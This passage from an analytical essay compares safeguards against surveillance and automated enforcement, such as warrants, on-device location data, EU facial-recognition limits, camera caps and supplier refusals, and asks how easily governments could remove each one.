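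Nobody outside the government can say whether the dispute changed how much surveillance took place. It showed that refusing a customer can seriously harm a supplier, while the customer finds a replacement within hours. It also drew public attention to purchased data, and OpenAI probably would not have added its clause without the dispute. Contract terms are also hard to enforce, because a supplier may not be able to see what a customer does on a classified network. Google's change to location data was much more effective because it did not rely on the customer keeping a promise.

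### How hard each safeguard is to remove

The table compares the safeguards by the step of the enforcement chain they act on. A rule that only a legislature can repeal usually lasts longer than one an agency wrote for itself, and a constitutional rule lasts longer still.

| Safeguard | Step | Evidence on volume | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrants for phone locations | Identifying | Geofence warrants still rose nearly twelvefold in two years | The Supreme Court |
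| Location data kept on phones | Identifying | Ended geofence searches of Google's data | Google, or a law requiring it to store the data |
| EU limits on live facial recognition | Identifying | Too early to tell | EU legislators |
| Approval for Section 702 searches | Identifying | Fell by about nine-tenths or more in a year | The FBI or Congress, depending on the rule |
| Cap on cameras | Detecting | Tickets stayed roughly level until the cap rose | The legislature |
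| Lower fines | Imposing the penalty | Lower the burden, with little effect on the number | The legislature |
| Fines paid to someone else | Collecting | Several cities switched cameras off | Legislators or voters, depending on the rule |
| Human review | Deciding | Large only if reviewers need real evidence | The legislature, or an agency that rushes its reviewers |
| Supplier refusal | Detecting and identifying | None visible | Any rival supplier |

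A government that controls its legislature and courts could remove nearly everything in the last column. Russia stopped complying with the European Court of Human Rights, so the judgment in Glukhin's favour did not restrict Moscow's cameras. Emergencies can also weaken safeguards in a democracy, though less severely. In urgent cases, *Chatrie* still lets police search without a warrant, and the EU lets them switch on the cameras before a judge approves. Such exceptions are reasonable, but they are safe only if somebody checks afterwards how often police use them.

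Some safeguards also have effects that outlast their repeal. A city that never bought cameras has to order and install them, and an agency that wants to detain more people has to find officers and cells. Data that nobody stored is even harder to replace. Congress could order Google to keep everyone's location history on its servers again, but police could search only the journeys people made after the order took effect.
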